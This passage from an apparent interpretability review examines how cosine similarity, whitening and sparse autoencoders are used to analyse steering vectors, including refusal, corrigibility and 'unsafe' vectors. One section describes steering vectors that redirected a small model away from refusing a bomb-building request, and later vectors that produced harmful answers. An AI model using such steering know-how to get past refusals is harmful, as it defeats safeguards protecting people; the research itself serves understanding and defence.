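Whether a cosine is "far above chance" depends on the formula's assumption that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how models represent true and false statements, activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. If trait vectors also lie mostly within 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors is 0.1, so a cosine of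 0.2 would not be unusual. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted only 57 to 63 effective dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, but they used 200 prompts, so they could not have found more than 199.

SAE features are not spread evenly either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the average feature in a 2-billion-parameter model had a cosine of 0.39 with its nearest neighbour in an SAE of about 16,000 features, and 0.55 in one of about 65,000. Random directions would give about 0.1. The angles between features also don't reliably follow meaning. In a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 20 pairs of features with opposite labels had about the same average cosine as random pairs. The two features closest to being opposite in direction, with a cosine of −0.99, had labels about the word "Great" in titles and about converting measurements.

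### What two vectors can share

Suppose that a trait vector is the sum of ten features of equal strength, all at right angles, and that a second trait vector shares five of them. The dot product is 5 and each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$, so

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{5}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.5$$

The cosine here equals the fraction of features the vectors share only because all the features are equally strong. Two vectors with two equally strong features each, one of them shared, also have a cosine of 0.5, so the cosine alone is not enough to tell whether two vectors share five features or one.

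The shared part may also have nothing to do with either trait. Let $a$ and $b$ be two unrelated traits, with length 1 and at right angles. The researchers elicit both with system prompts that tell the model to play a character, so each vector also picks up a roleplay component $2r$, where $r$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to both traits. Then

$$\cos(a + 2r,\; b + 2r) = \frac{4}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5} = 0.8$$

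Two traits with nothing in common now look nearly the same. Vectors for the same trait can also look different. If two research groups extract the same trait $a$, but one also picks up roleplay $r$ and the other an equally strong formal tone $t$, the cosine between $a + 2r$ and $a + 2t$ is only 0.2. The "evil" vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from descriptions, dialogues and stories could therefore share the same core despite their low cosines.

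Subtracting the same control answers from two traits can also make their vectors overlap. If the mean activations for two traits and a set of neutral answers are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. Subtracting the neutral mean from each trait mean then gives two vectors 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Every refusal direction in the study by Joad and colleagues used harmless requests as its negative examples, so some of the typical overlap of 0.4 to 0.6 may come from sharing them. The recipe for "evil" instead subtracts answers that show the opposite trait, which reduces this effect only if the opposites of different traits also differ.

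### Dependence on coordinates

Cosines also depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its information. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed this for the last step of a language model. At that point the model has one vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far and an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ it could write next, and it computes

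$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

Suppose we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every text vector by $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of its transpose. The two changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same, but the angles between the output vectors can change. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so its value is the same for both sets of angles.

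Park and colleagues proposed choosing the geometry by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other, as with a word's language and its gender: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which such concepts are always perpendicular. Their estimate of it is

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

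where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using the inverse covariance is equivalent to whitening, which means rescaling the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. The formula rests on the assumption that one concept in a randomly chosen word tells us almost nothing about a separable one. It is also only one of a family of inner products that satisfy the conditions, and Park and colleagues had no principle for picking it out.

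They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different pairs of languages, overlapped. The formula also produced working steering vectors. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" but did not change the relative probability of "king" and "King".

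Golechha and colleagues objected that whitening makes almost anything look perpendicular. They applied the same method to Gemma, using datasets designed to make it fail. Words for joy came out unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Categories filled with random objects gave the same right angles as real ones, and so did random vectors used in place of a trained model's output vectors. These results remove most of the support for the finding that separable concepts are perpendicular. The objection does not affect the steering results, which are separate evidence.

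In recommender systems, the cosine similarity between learned vectors can depend on an arbitrary choice of scaling. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest from their dot product. With one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate of all the user vectors by any nonzero number and dividing the same coordinate of the item vectors by it leaves the predictions unchanged but can greatly change the cosines between items. In one special case, a valid scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. A second objective, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues note that these are not necessarily the most meaningful ones. They proved their results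 only for linear models but expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the training objective causes the problem. If training forces all vectors to have length 1, as in many systems for comparing sentences or images, rescaling a coordinate would violate the constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling of coordinates has already affected their directions. This defence is sound for models trained with the constraint, but it does not cover trait vectors, because nobody trains a chatbot's activations so that their cosines measure similarity between traits.

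### Coordinates inside the model

Trait vectors usually come from the residual stream in the middle of a model, which Park and colleagues did not study. There is less freedom to stretch the space there, because most current models divide each activation by its overall size before passing it to a layer. Stretching would change these sizes in ways that the next layer's weights can't undo. Rotating the space would not change them, but it also leaves all cosines unchanged. The cosine between two residual-stream vectors is therefore well defined for a given model, though it may not be meaningful.

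Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the answer is different inside attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens. Each attention head compares vectors called queries and keys through their dot product. As in the last step, one can transform the queries and compensate in the keys without changing the model's behaviour, so cosines between keys do not describe the function that the model computes. Yao and colleagues accept that anyone can measure the geometry of a trained model's particular weights. However, to draw a more general conclusion from that geometry, a researcher has to show that it stays the same across training runs.

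Cosine similarity can mislead when it is used to compare a steering vector with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait from an activation as a weighted sum of its numbers. Probe weights and steering vectors are lists of the same length, but they respond to a change of coordinates in opposite ways. Suppose a steering vector and a probe are both $(1, 1)$, so their cosine is 1. If the first axis stretches by a factor of 3, the steering vector becomes $(3, 1)$. The probe must become $(1/3, 1)$ to give the same readings, and the cosine falls to 0.6.

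Every SAE feature has a reading direction in the encoder and a writing direction in the decoder. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, the cosine similarity between a feature's two directions averaged only about 0.72 to 0.76. Anyone reporting that a trait vector "matches" a feature should therefore specify which direction they compared it with.

### Centring, whitening and removing shared parts

The simplest correction is centring, or subtracting the mean activation. Suppose that all activations share a component of length 10, and that the remaining parts of two of them have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to the shared component. The cosine between these two activations is 100/101, or about 0.99, but it falls to zero when the shared component is removed. Centring is appropriate only if the mean is irrelevant to the comparison. If the sample consists only of polite answers, for example,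 subtracting the mean also removes politeness.

Centring changes the cosine between a trait vector and an activation, but not the cosine between two trait vectors computed as differences in means, because the subtraction already cancels the common component. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the direction that best controlled when models called external tools was nearly perpendicular to the activations it acted on. If those activations contained a large constant component, we would expect low cosines whatever the vector does. For models that turn whole texts into vectors, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether the vectors are spread evenly enough for cosine to be reliable.

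Whitening corrects for the few directions in which activations vary most. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides strong evidence for a correction of this kind in probes. It compares probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ using

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If activations barely vary in some direction, a probe's weight in that direction cannot affect its classifications, and the formula gives it little influence. This measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well a probe trained on one domain worked on another. Plain cosine explained 56 per cent, and in one condition only 1 per cent. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same contrast in all eight combinations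 of model, layer and concept it covered.

For trait vectors, the corresponding formula has $\Sigma^{-1}$ in place of $\Sigma$, as in the causal inner product. Both formulas give the whitened cosine, which is the cosine one would get after stretching the space until the activations vary equally in every direction. They differ because stretching changes probes and steering vectors in opposite ways. The inverse amplifies the directions in which activations vary least, where much of the measured variation may be noise. It does not exist if the sample has fewer activations than dimensions, unless researchers add further assumptions. The whitened cosine's success with probes does not show that it would predict the effects of steering.

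Researchers can also remove a known shared component. In the roleplay example, projecting out $r$ lowers the cosine from 0.8 to 0. This result is right if the roleplay component comes only from the prompts, but wrong if acting a part belongs to both traits. A related method subtracts the average of all the trait vectors from each one, which can make perpendicular trait vectors look opposed. If $k$ vectors have equal lengths and are all perpendicular, every pair ends up with a cosine of $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.5 for three traits.

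### Different directions, same behaviour

Even a correct angle does not reveal what a vector does. The non-identifiability argument of Venkatesh and Kurapath gives one reason. For a small push $\alpha v$, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

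$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two steering vectors have the same effect. Since $v_0$ can have any length, the cosine between $v$ and $v + v_0$ can be as close to zero as one likes. The proof requires such a $v_0$ to exist, and it must work for every prompt even though $J$ changes with the prompt. In practice, a direction with a very small effect would be enough.

The experiments support the argument less well than the algebra does. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to their steering vectors, which changed classifier scores for traits such as politeness by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. But when the added vectors had the same length as the steering vectors, they changed the model's output scores a great deal. In Qwen2.5-3B they moved these scores by 41 units for formality and 118 for truthfulness, about as far as the steering vectors did (44 and 113).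 In another test, the classifier differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers per activation, started with a vector of length 7 that made the model write Python code even when it was asked how to build a bomb. An optimiser then searched for a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that had the same effect on activations eight layers later, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. More than 800 of these mutually perpendicular vectors made the model write code. After about the thousandth, most of the vectors produced refusals or harmful answers instead.

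One possible explanation is that all these vectors have a small component along a single "code" direction. The squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so 800 of them could each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035, with it. The new vectors were about 20 long, which would give each a component of 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component. This explanation is also consistent with some of the new vectors no longer producing code when shortened to length 7.

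However, if this explanation were right, the average of the vectors should still produce code, because averaging keeps the shared component at full size while shrinking the rest. Instead, the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal. A reader pointed out that averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector only about 4.5 long. When the experimenter scaled the averages back up, they did produce code. Total length therefore seems to matter, which a single direction with a fixed threshold cannot explain.

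Another reader objected that the result was unsurprising, because the layers in between are nonlinear and the optimiser had searched specifically for different inputs that they turn into the same output. When this reader steered the model with the code vectors, the later activations were nearly parallel, whereas random steering vectors gave later activations with low cosines. The directions may also be artificial, since most needed almost three times the length of the original, and the experiment does not show that the model uses any of them when it writes code without steering. Even with these objections, a right angle between two vectors does not show that they have separate functions, because vectors that are perpendicular at one layer can have the same effect a few layers later. This is why Wollschläger and colleagues required more than right angles before they called two refusal directions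 independent.

### Similar directions, different behaviour

High cosines are not conclusive either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. Vectors for different kinds of cue in the prompt shared a direction only in Gemma-3 12B, the model in which steering worked. Three of its four vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The paper also compares vectors extracted from different datasets for a single kind of cue. In Qwen-3.5 9B, these had moderate cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, although steering had no effect in that model. Vectors can be similar because they share something the model doesn't use, or because the extraction method makes the same mistake each time. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found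 some overlap between vectors for behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, but steering with them had clearly different effects.

A match between an SAE feature and a known concept can mislead in the same way. One experiment checked SAEs against a toy network whose true features were known in advance. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 features matched by cosine were never active when the true feature appeared alone. One of these had a cosine of 0.92 with the true direction, and researchers commonly count a feature as recovered at 0.9 or above. In the best SAE, this happened for 2 of 22. The decoder direction was right, but the encoder did not activate the feature. The failure rate may be quite different in SAEs for real language models, but comparing decoder directions by cosine cannot detect this failure in any SAE.

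### Cosine as a first filter

Cosine remains useful for deciding what to test. Comparing a trait vector with 131,072 features takes a single matrix multiplication, while steering with each feature and judging the answers would take millions of generated texts. In *Look Before You Steer*, a feature's highest cosine with any other feature helped predict how easily that feature could steer the model, but how often features were active together was not a reliable predictor. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between cosine and ease of steering was 0.49 in magnitude. This leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank unexplained, so the correlation is strong enough to help choose features to test but too weak to support a conclusion about any one feature.

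A filter based on cosine similarity can also miss features that affect behaviour. A feature with a cosine of 0.2 with the trait vector accounts for only 4 per cent of the vector's squared length, but it may have a large effect on behaviour, while a feature with a cosine of 0.6 may only change the tone. Researchers can reduce this risk by also testing some features with low cosines.

### Checks for a reported cosine

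A reported cosine needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly where in the model they read the activations, how they produced the vectors, and whether every step of the analysis fits the final claim. For trait vectors, these details include the layer, the token positions, the control answers and any centring or whitening.

The next thing to know is how high the cosine could have been. Researchers can split the answers for each trait in half, build a vector from each half and compare the two. If the halves agree with cosines of $r_1$ for one trait and $r_2$ for the other, and the differences between halves are random noise, the expected cosine between the two traits is

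$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

With $r_1 = r_2 = 0.6$, even two identical traits would have a measured cosine of about 0.6. Joad and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they rebuilt their refusal directions from different samples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a related check on a single vector, the average cosine between the vector and the difference within each pair of activations used to compute it. A low average means the vector describes most of the pairs poorly.

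The chance baseline should come from real activations too. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* includes two suitable controls, random vectors of the same length and vectors built after shuffling the labels of the examples. Shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline than $1/\sqrt d$, because the resulting vectors lie in directions along which the activations vary. They cannot reveal overlap from a shared prompt format, since shuffling mixes the two formats together. To detect that overlap, researchers need vectors for several unrelated traits, extracted with the same prompts and controls. If "evil" has a cosine of 0.5 with both "sycophantic" and "fond of gardening", the overlap is little evidence of a specific link between evil and sycophancy.

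The last check is to steer with the parts. Any vector $u$ splits into a part along the other vector $v$ and a remainder perpendicular to it:

$$u = (u \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v + u_\perp$$

If $u$ and $v$ have a cosine of 0.3, the part of $u$ along $v$ has 30 per cent of $u$'s length and the remainder has 95 per cent, so researchers should test both parts at their original lengths and again at equal lengths. If the remainder produces the trait as strongly as $u$ does, the overlap with $v$ was not needed for the behaviour. If only the part along $v$ produces the trait, that part accounts for the whole effect, even though the cosine is only 0.3.

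## Taking a vector for unsafe answers apart

Testing the parts of a trait vector is only informative if those are the right parts. Researchers have four main ways to find them with a sparse autoencoder, which can give different results for the same vector.

1. Pass the vector through the encoder as if it were an ordinary activation, and read off the feature strengths.
2. Compute the cosine between the vector and every decoder direction, and take the features with the highest values. Researchers also use this method on fine-tuned models.
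3. Search for a small set of decoder directions whose weighted sum comes close to the vector.
4. Run both sets of text through the SAE and subtract the average feature strengths. These differences are the weights $\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}$ in the decomposition given earlier.

### A vector with a negative part

Suppose that an SAE has features for callousness and warmth, with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1 and at right angles. The cruel answers contain one unit of callousness and the kind answers one unit of warmth, so the trait vector is

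$$v = d_1 - d_2$$

Suppose also, for simplicity, that the encoder has no bias term and computes each feature's activation by taking the dot product of its input with that feature's decoder direction. It computes $v \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $v \cdot d_2 = -1$, sets the negative value to zero and returns $d_1$ alone. This result omits half of the vector's squared length and doesn't show that steering with $v$ also makes the model colder.

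We can add a third feature, $d_3$, that was not active in either set of answers. It is perpendicular to $d_1$ and has a cosine of −0.82 with $d_2$. Its dot product with $v$ is 0.82, so the encoder returns $d_1 + 0.82\,d_3$. This describes the answers worse than $d_1$ alone does, but its cosine with $v$ is higher, at 0.91 rather than 0.71. A better reconstruction can therefore include features that were not active in the answers.

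| Method | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Cosine with $v$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.58 |
| Sparse fit, negative weights allowed | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference in average strength | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Ranking by cosine keeps the minus sign but still makes $d_3$ look relevant. A sparse fit gets the right answer here, but it would be unreliable if $d_3$ were nearly opposite to $d_2$, because adding one would then be almost the same as subtracting the other. Only the difference in average strengths uses the fact that $d_3$ was never active.

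### Fitting a sparse sum

*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, describes one way to do the fitting. An optimiser adjusts the weights on the decoder directions to raise the cosine similarity between their weighted sum and the target vector, with a penalty for each nonzero weight. Varying the penalty shows how many features a given cosine similarity requires.

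The number matters because even a random vector can be partly fitted. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the single best-matching feature accounts for about 0.5 per cent of a random vector's squared length. Fifty features, chosen by repeating the search on what remains each time, would account for a little over 20 per cent, which gives a cosine of nearly 0.5. A 50-feature fit to a trait vector would need a much higher cosine than that to be meaningful.

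Some traits need very few features. In a 2024 experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, researchers rebuilt a refusal vector from two features. One was most active on apologies and the other on warnings about obscene content. The rebuilt vector controlled refusal at least as well as the original, although the test used only 100 samples. Subtracting average feature strengths picked out the same two features, so the fit is less likely to have found them by accident. The approach worked less well for sycophancy, where three features gave a weaker version of the vector in Phi-3. In Google's Gemma models, the researchers found no small combination of features that reproduced the sycophancy vector's effect.

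### Why the encoder misleads

The warning against using the encoder comes from Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main case was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They built a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B from 340 pairs of multiple-choice prompts and passed it through a public SAE. For comparison, they did the same with a vector of zeros, which has no content to decompose. The results were almost the same. The most active feature, number 4888, had a strength of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zero vector, and the two vectors shared four of their top five features.

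The cause was the encoder's constant bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$. A trait vector is much shorter than a typical activation, so the bias outweighs anything the vector contributes. Making the vector longer does not solve the problem, because the vector also lacks a component that the bias normally cancels. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888 whatever the text is about, and the SAE has learned a bias of about 86 to cancel it. Activations from both sets of prompts contain this component, so subtracting one mean from the other removes it.

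The encoder also cannot assign negative weights. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative set and so needed a negative weight. The values for $d_2$ and $d_3$ in the example above come from a real pair of features. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts and feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but their cosine was −0.82, so the encoder gave 3517 a positive strength and 14004 a strength of zero.

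Mayne and colleagues suggested subtracting feature strengths instead, since the SAE then receives only ordinary activations and the differences can be negative. They had not yet tested this, and noted that it combines the SAE's errors on two activations rather than one.

### An autoencoder for differences

Another solution is to train an SAE on differences from the start. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* with two pairs of datasets. For an "unsafe" vector, they took prompts and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, which is graded by severity of harm, and subtracted the safe ones from those in the most harmful grade. For a "biomedical" vector, they subtracted general instructions and answers from medical research questions and answers. They sampled 8,192 examples from each dataset and used two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at layers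 halfway and three quarters of the way through.

An activation reflects both the token itself and its context. To cancel the token's contribution, they paired every token in the unsafe answers with the safe token whose activation was most similar, and subtracted one activation from the other. They then trained an SAE on the differences. It had only 16 features, with an average of four active at a time, and no constant in the decoder, so it rebuilt each difference as a sum of up to 16 directions with positive weights. It can still represent negative amounts, because "less warmth" can be a direction of its own. In the example above, such an SAE could learn $d_1$ and $-d_2$ as two features and return both.

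They scaled the whole trait vector to the usual length of the differences and passed it through the new SAE. The rebuilt vector had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original, while sixteen random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically reach 0.06. Some of this accuracy is expected, because the trait vector is close to an average of the training data and errors in individual differences partly cancel. The rebuilt vector used 9 to 14 of the 16 features, whereas a single difference used about four. The average therefore combines features that rarely occur together in a single difference, as the combination view predicts.

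To label the features, the researchers steered the models with each one and had GPT-5.4 describe how the answers to everyday instructions changed. Other prompts to language models then removed features that were irrelevant to the dataset, had labels that did not match their effects, or duplicated others. For the "unsafe" vector, four to seven features remained in each setting:

| Model and depth | Components of the "unsafe" vector |
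|---|---|
| Qwen, halfway | cyberattacks; explosives; human trafficking; social media; misinformation; calling the subject illegal and strictly regulated; treating the task as a hypothetical illegal operation |
| Qwen, three quarters | manipulative relationships; propaganda; breaking into computers; secret communication; calling the request illegal or unethical |
| Llama, halfway | breaking into computers; avoiding detection; disinformation; critical infrastructure; grooming of victims; calling the request illegal |
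| Llama, three quarters | disruption; emotional manipulation; hacking; explosives |

Most of these parts are subjects of the harmful answers. A dataset with many answers about hacking and bombs will produce a vector with parts for those subjects, and a dataset about other crimes would presumably produce other parts. The table is therefore better evidence of what the dataset covered than of whether a disposition to cause harm has several components. The part for manipulative relationships is closer to a trait, but it too could be a subject that the model writes about.

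Calling a request illegal differs from the other components because it is a way of responding and works against the rest of the vector. It may be there because a model detects that text is harmful even while processing an answer that complies. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed this refusing component, the models responded differently to harmful requests, mainly at the earlier layer, so it appears to have an effect of its own.

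### How consistent the parts are

If a vector mixes several concepts, steering with it should bring out different concepts in different answers. To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the models on 128 everyday instructions. For each instruction, a language model named the most prominent concept that steering had introduced. The researchers turned these names into vectors with a text-embedding model and averaged the cosine similarities between all pairs, so a direction that always introduced the same concept would score close to 1.

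The next table gives the scores for the undivided trait vector and the average for the SAE's components. The other two columns are controls. Numbers in brackets show how many directions remained after filtering.

| Vector, model and depth | Undivided | SAE | Random differences | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Qwen, halfway | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Biomedical, Qwen, three quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
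| Biomedical, Llama, halfway | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Biomedical, Llama, three quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe, Qwen, halfway | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) | 0.384 (7) |
| Unsafe, Qwen, three quarters | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) | 0.446 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama, halfway | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama, three quarters | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none | 0.385 (1) |

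The SAE's components were more consistent than the undivided vector in seven of the eight settings. The largest gap was for the "unsafe" vector halfway through Llama, where the components scored 0.551 and the undivided vector 0.193. The exception was halfway through Qwen, where the undivided vector scored 0.504 and the components 0.438. That undivided vector mostly brought out cyberattacks, so it was already narrow. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the components scored higher in this setting too, at 0.574 compared with 0.505.

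A low score for the undivided vector doesn't prove that it is a mixture. A single direction that made a model generally harmful could also score low, because it might put poison in a recipe and a burglary in a travel plan, which would count as different concepts. Narrow subjects score well on this measure almost by definition. The researchers also used strong steering. In the settings that produced the labels, the vectors were 0.8 or 1.0 times as long as an average activation. Language models did all the judging, and there were no human-labelled answers to check them against.

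Steering with the same component moved the embeddings of the answers in similar directions across instructions, while steering with different components moved them in much less similar directions. This is evidence that the components have separate effects, although the filtering had already removed components that seemed to overlap.

### Filtering and singular vectors

The filtering could also have produced much of the gain in consistency, because it kept only directions whose effects matched their labels. To check, Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the 16 learned features with 16 differences picked at random from the training data and filtered them in the same way. Some random differences survived in seven settings, and they beat the undivided vector in five of them. In the six of those seven settings where the SAE beat the undivided vector, the average gain was 0.066 for the random differences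 and 0.225 for the SAE. By this measure, filtering accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the improvement, but the share ranges from nothing in two settings to over 90 per cent in the biomedical setting at the later layer of Llama. The SAE also produced 36 usable directions in total, compared with 13 from the random differences.

The second control was singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the perpendicular directions that best account for a set of vectors. It has no preference for sparse combinations, which in theory is a weakness. If the real components are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, a method may recover them only up to a mixture,

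$$\hat a_k = \sum_j L_{jk}\, a_j$$

where the matrix $L$ contains the mixing weights. Such mixtures can describe the data equally well, but steering with any one of them may change several concepts at once, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) points out. Sparse training is meant to prevent this.

SVD and the SAE scored about the same on the consistency measure, averaging 0.41 and 0.40 over the eight settings, with SVD higher in five. But the components they produced were different. SVD divided the "unsafe" vector into parts such as safety precautions, legal compliance, passwords and empathy, and at the later layer of Llama its only surviving direction was the word "online". Since two methods can split the same differences into different sets of components that are about equally consistent, consistent components may not be the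 model's own.

The number of parts also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Halfway through Qwen's layers, increasing the SAE from 16 features to 32, 64 and 128 raised the number of surviving components from 7 to 8, 18 and 33. With 64 features, malware, software vulnerabilities and attacks that overload websites had separate components. SVD produced only 11 components at the largest size. A second random seed gave broadly similar subjects but a different number of components, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim to have found a unique decomposition.

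### Whether features steer better than the whole vector

If a trait is a combination of features, one might hope to steer better with the right features than with the undivided vector. The best-known comparison went the other way. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested a range of steering methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE features, and the difference-in-means vectors used 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it. A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean

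$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero.

Difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.239 and single SAE features 0.165, while telling the model in a prompt to include the concept scored 0.894. The lowest score above zero that an answer can get is 1, so at most 24 per cent of the answers steered with a difference in means, and 17 per cent of those steered with a feature, met all three criteria even minimally. The difference in means did better than the feature on 59 per cent of concepts, with ties counted as half.

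Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels could explain part of the gap. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to scores of any kind, steering with it will fail a test about baseball. They therefore also chose features by how well each one separated examples with the concept from examples without it. This raised the concept detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

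A feature may respond to one thing in a text but cause another when used for steering. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next. They measured such effects by running steered and unsteered text back through the SAE and taking the difference in average feature strengths. They then learned a linear map from 50,000 steering vectors and their effects, and used it to build vectors aimed at a chosen feature.

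These vectors had the highest score, success multiplied by coherence, on seven of nine subjects. For London, they scored 0.575, against 0.009 for a difference in means and 0.007 for the single most relevant feature. Between the two older methods, the single feature was ahead on five subjects and the difference in means on four, so the advantage of the difference in means in *AxBench* is not universal.

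Choosing features by their effect on the output also helps. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that steering worked better after discarding features that had little influence on the words they were expected to promote. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited *AxBench* with better labels. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to user tags on posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches that passed a similar test of influence. In the original benchmark, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, had scored about 0.6 on this model. Steering with the selected features came close to that score on several forums, but prompting still did better.

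Bad labels are therefore a good explanation for much of the poor result in 2025, but the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. The tags were simpler than the original labels, and prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature and compared their results with the published scores for difference-in-means vectors for other concepts.

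### Vectors built from many features

All these tests compare a whole vector with a single feature. If a trait is a combination of features, a single feature should often do worse, because it is only part of the trait. A vector built from many features is a fairer comparison. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared this kind of vector directly with a whole vector on three tasks: making a model's text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and controlling what it does when a prompt contradicts its knowledge. They kept the features whose average strengths differed most between the positive and negative sets of text and added up their decoder directions, with negative weights for features that were stronger in the negative set.

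The table gives the percentage of successful outputs.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Difference in means | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, conflicting knowledge | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, conflicting knowledge | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 46.9 |
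| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 |

The selected features did better in five of the six comparisons, so leaving out much of the difference between the texts seems to have helped. This fits the idea that a difference in means contains parts that do not contribute to the trait. But the two kinds of vector may also have pushed the models by different amounts. For sentiment in Llama, where the gain was largest, fluency fell from 4.37 to 3.98.

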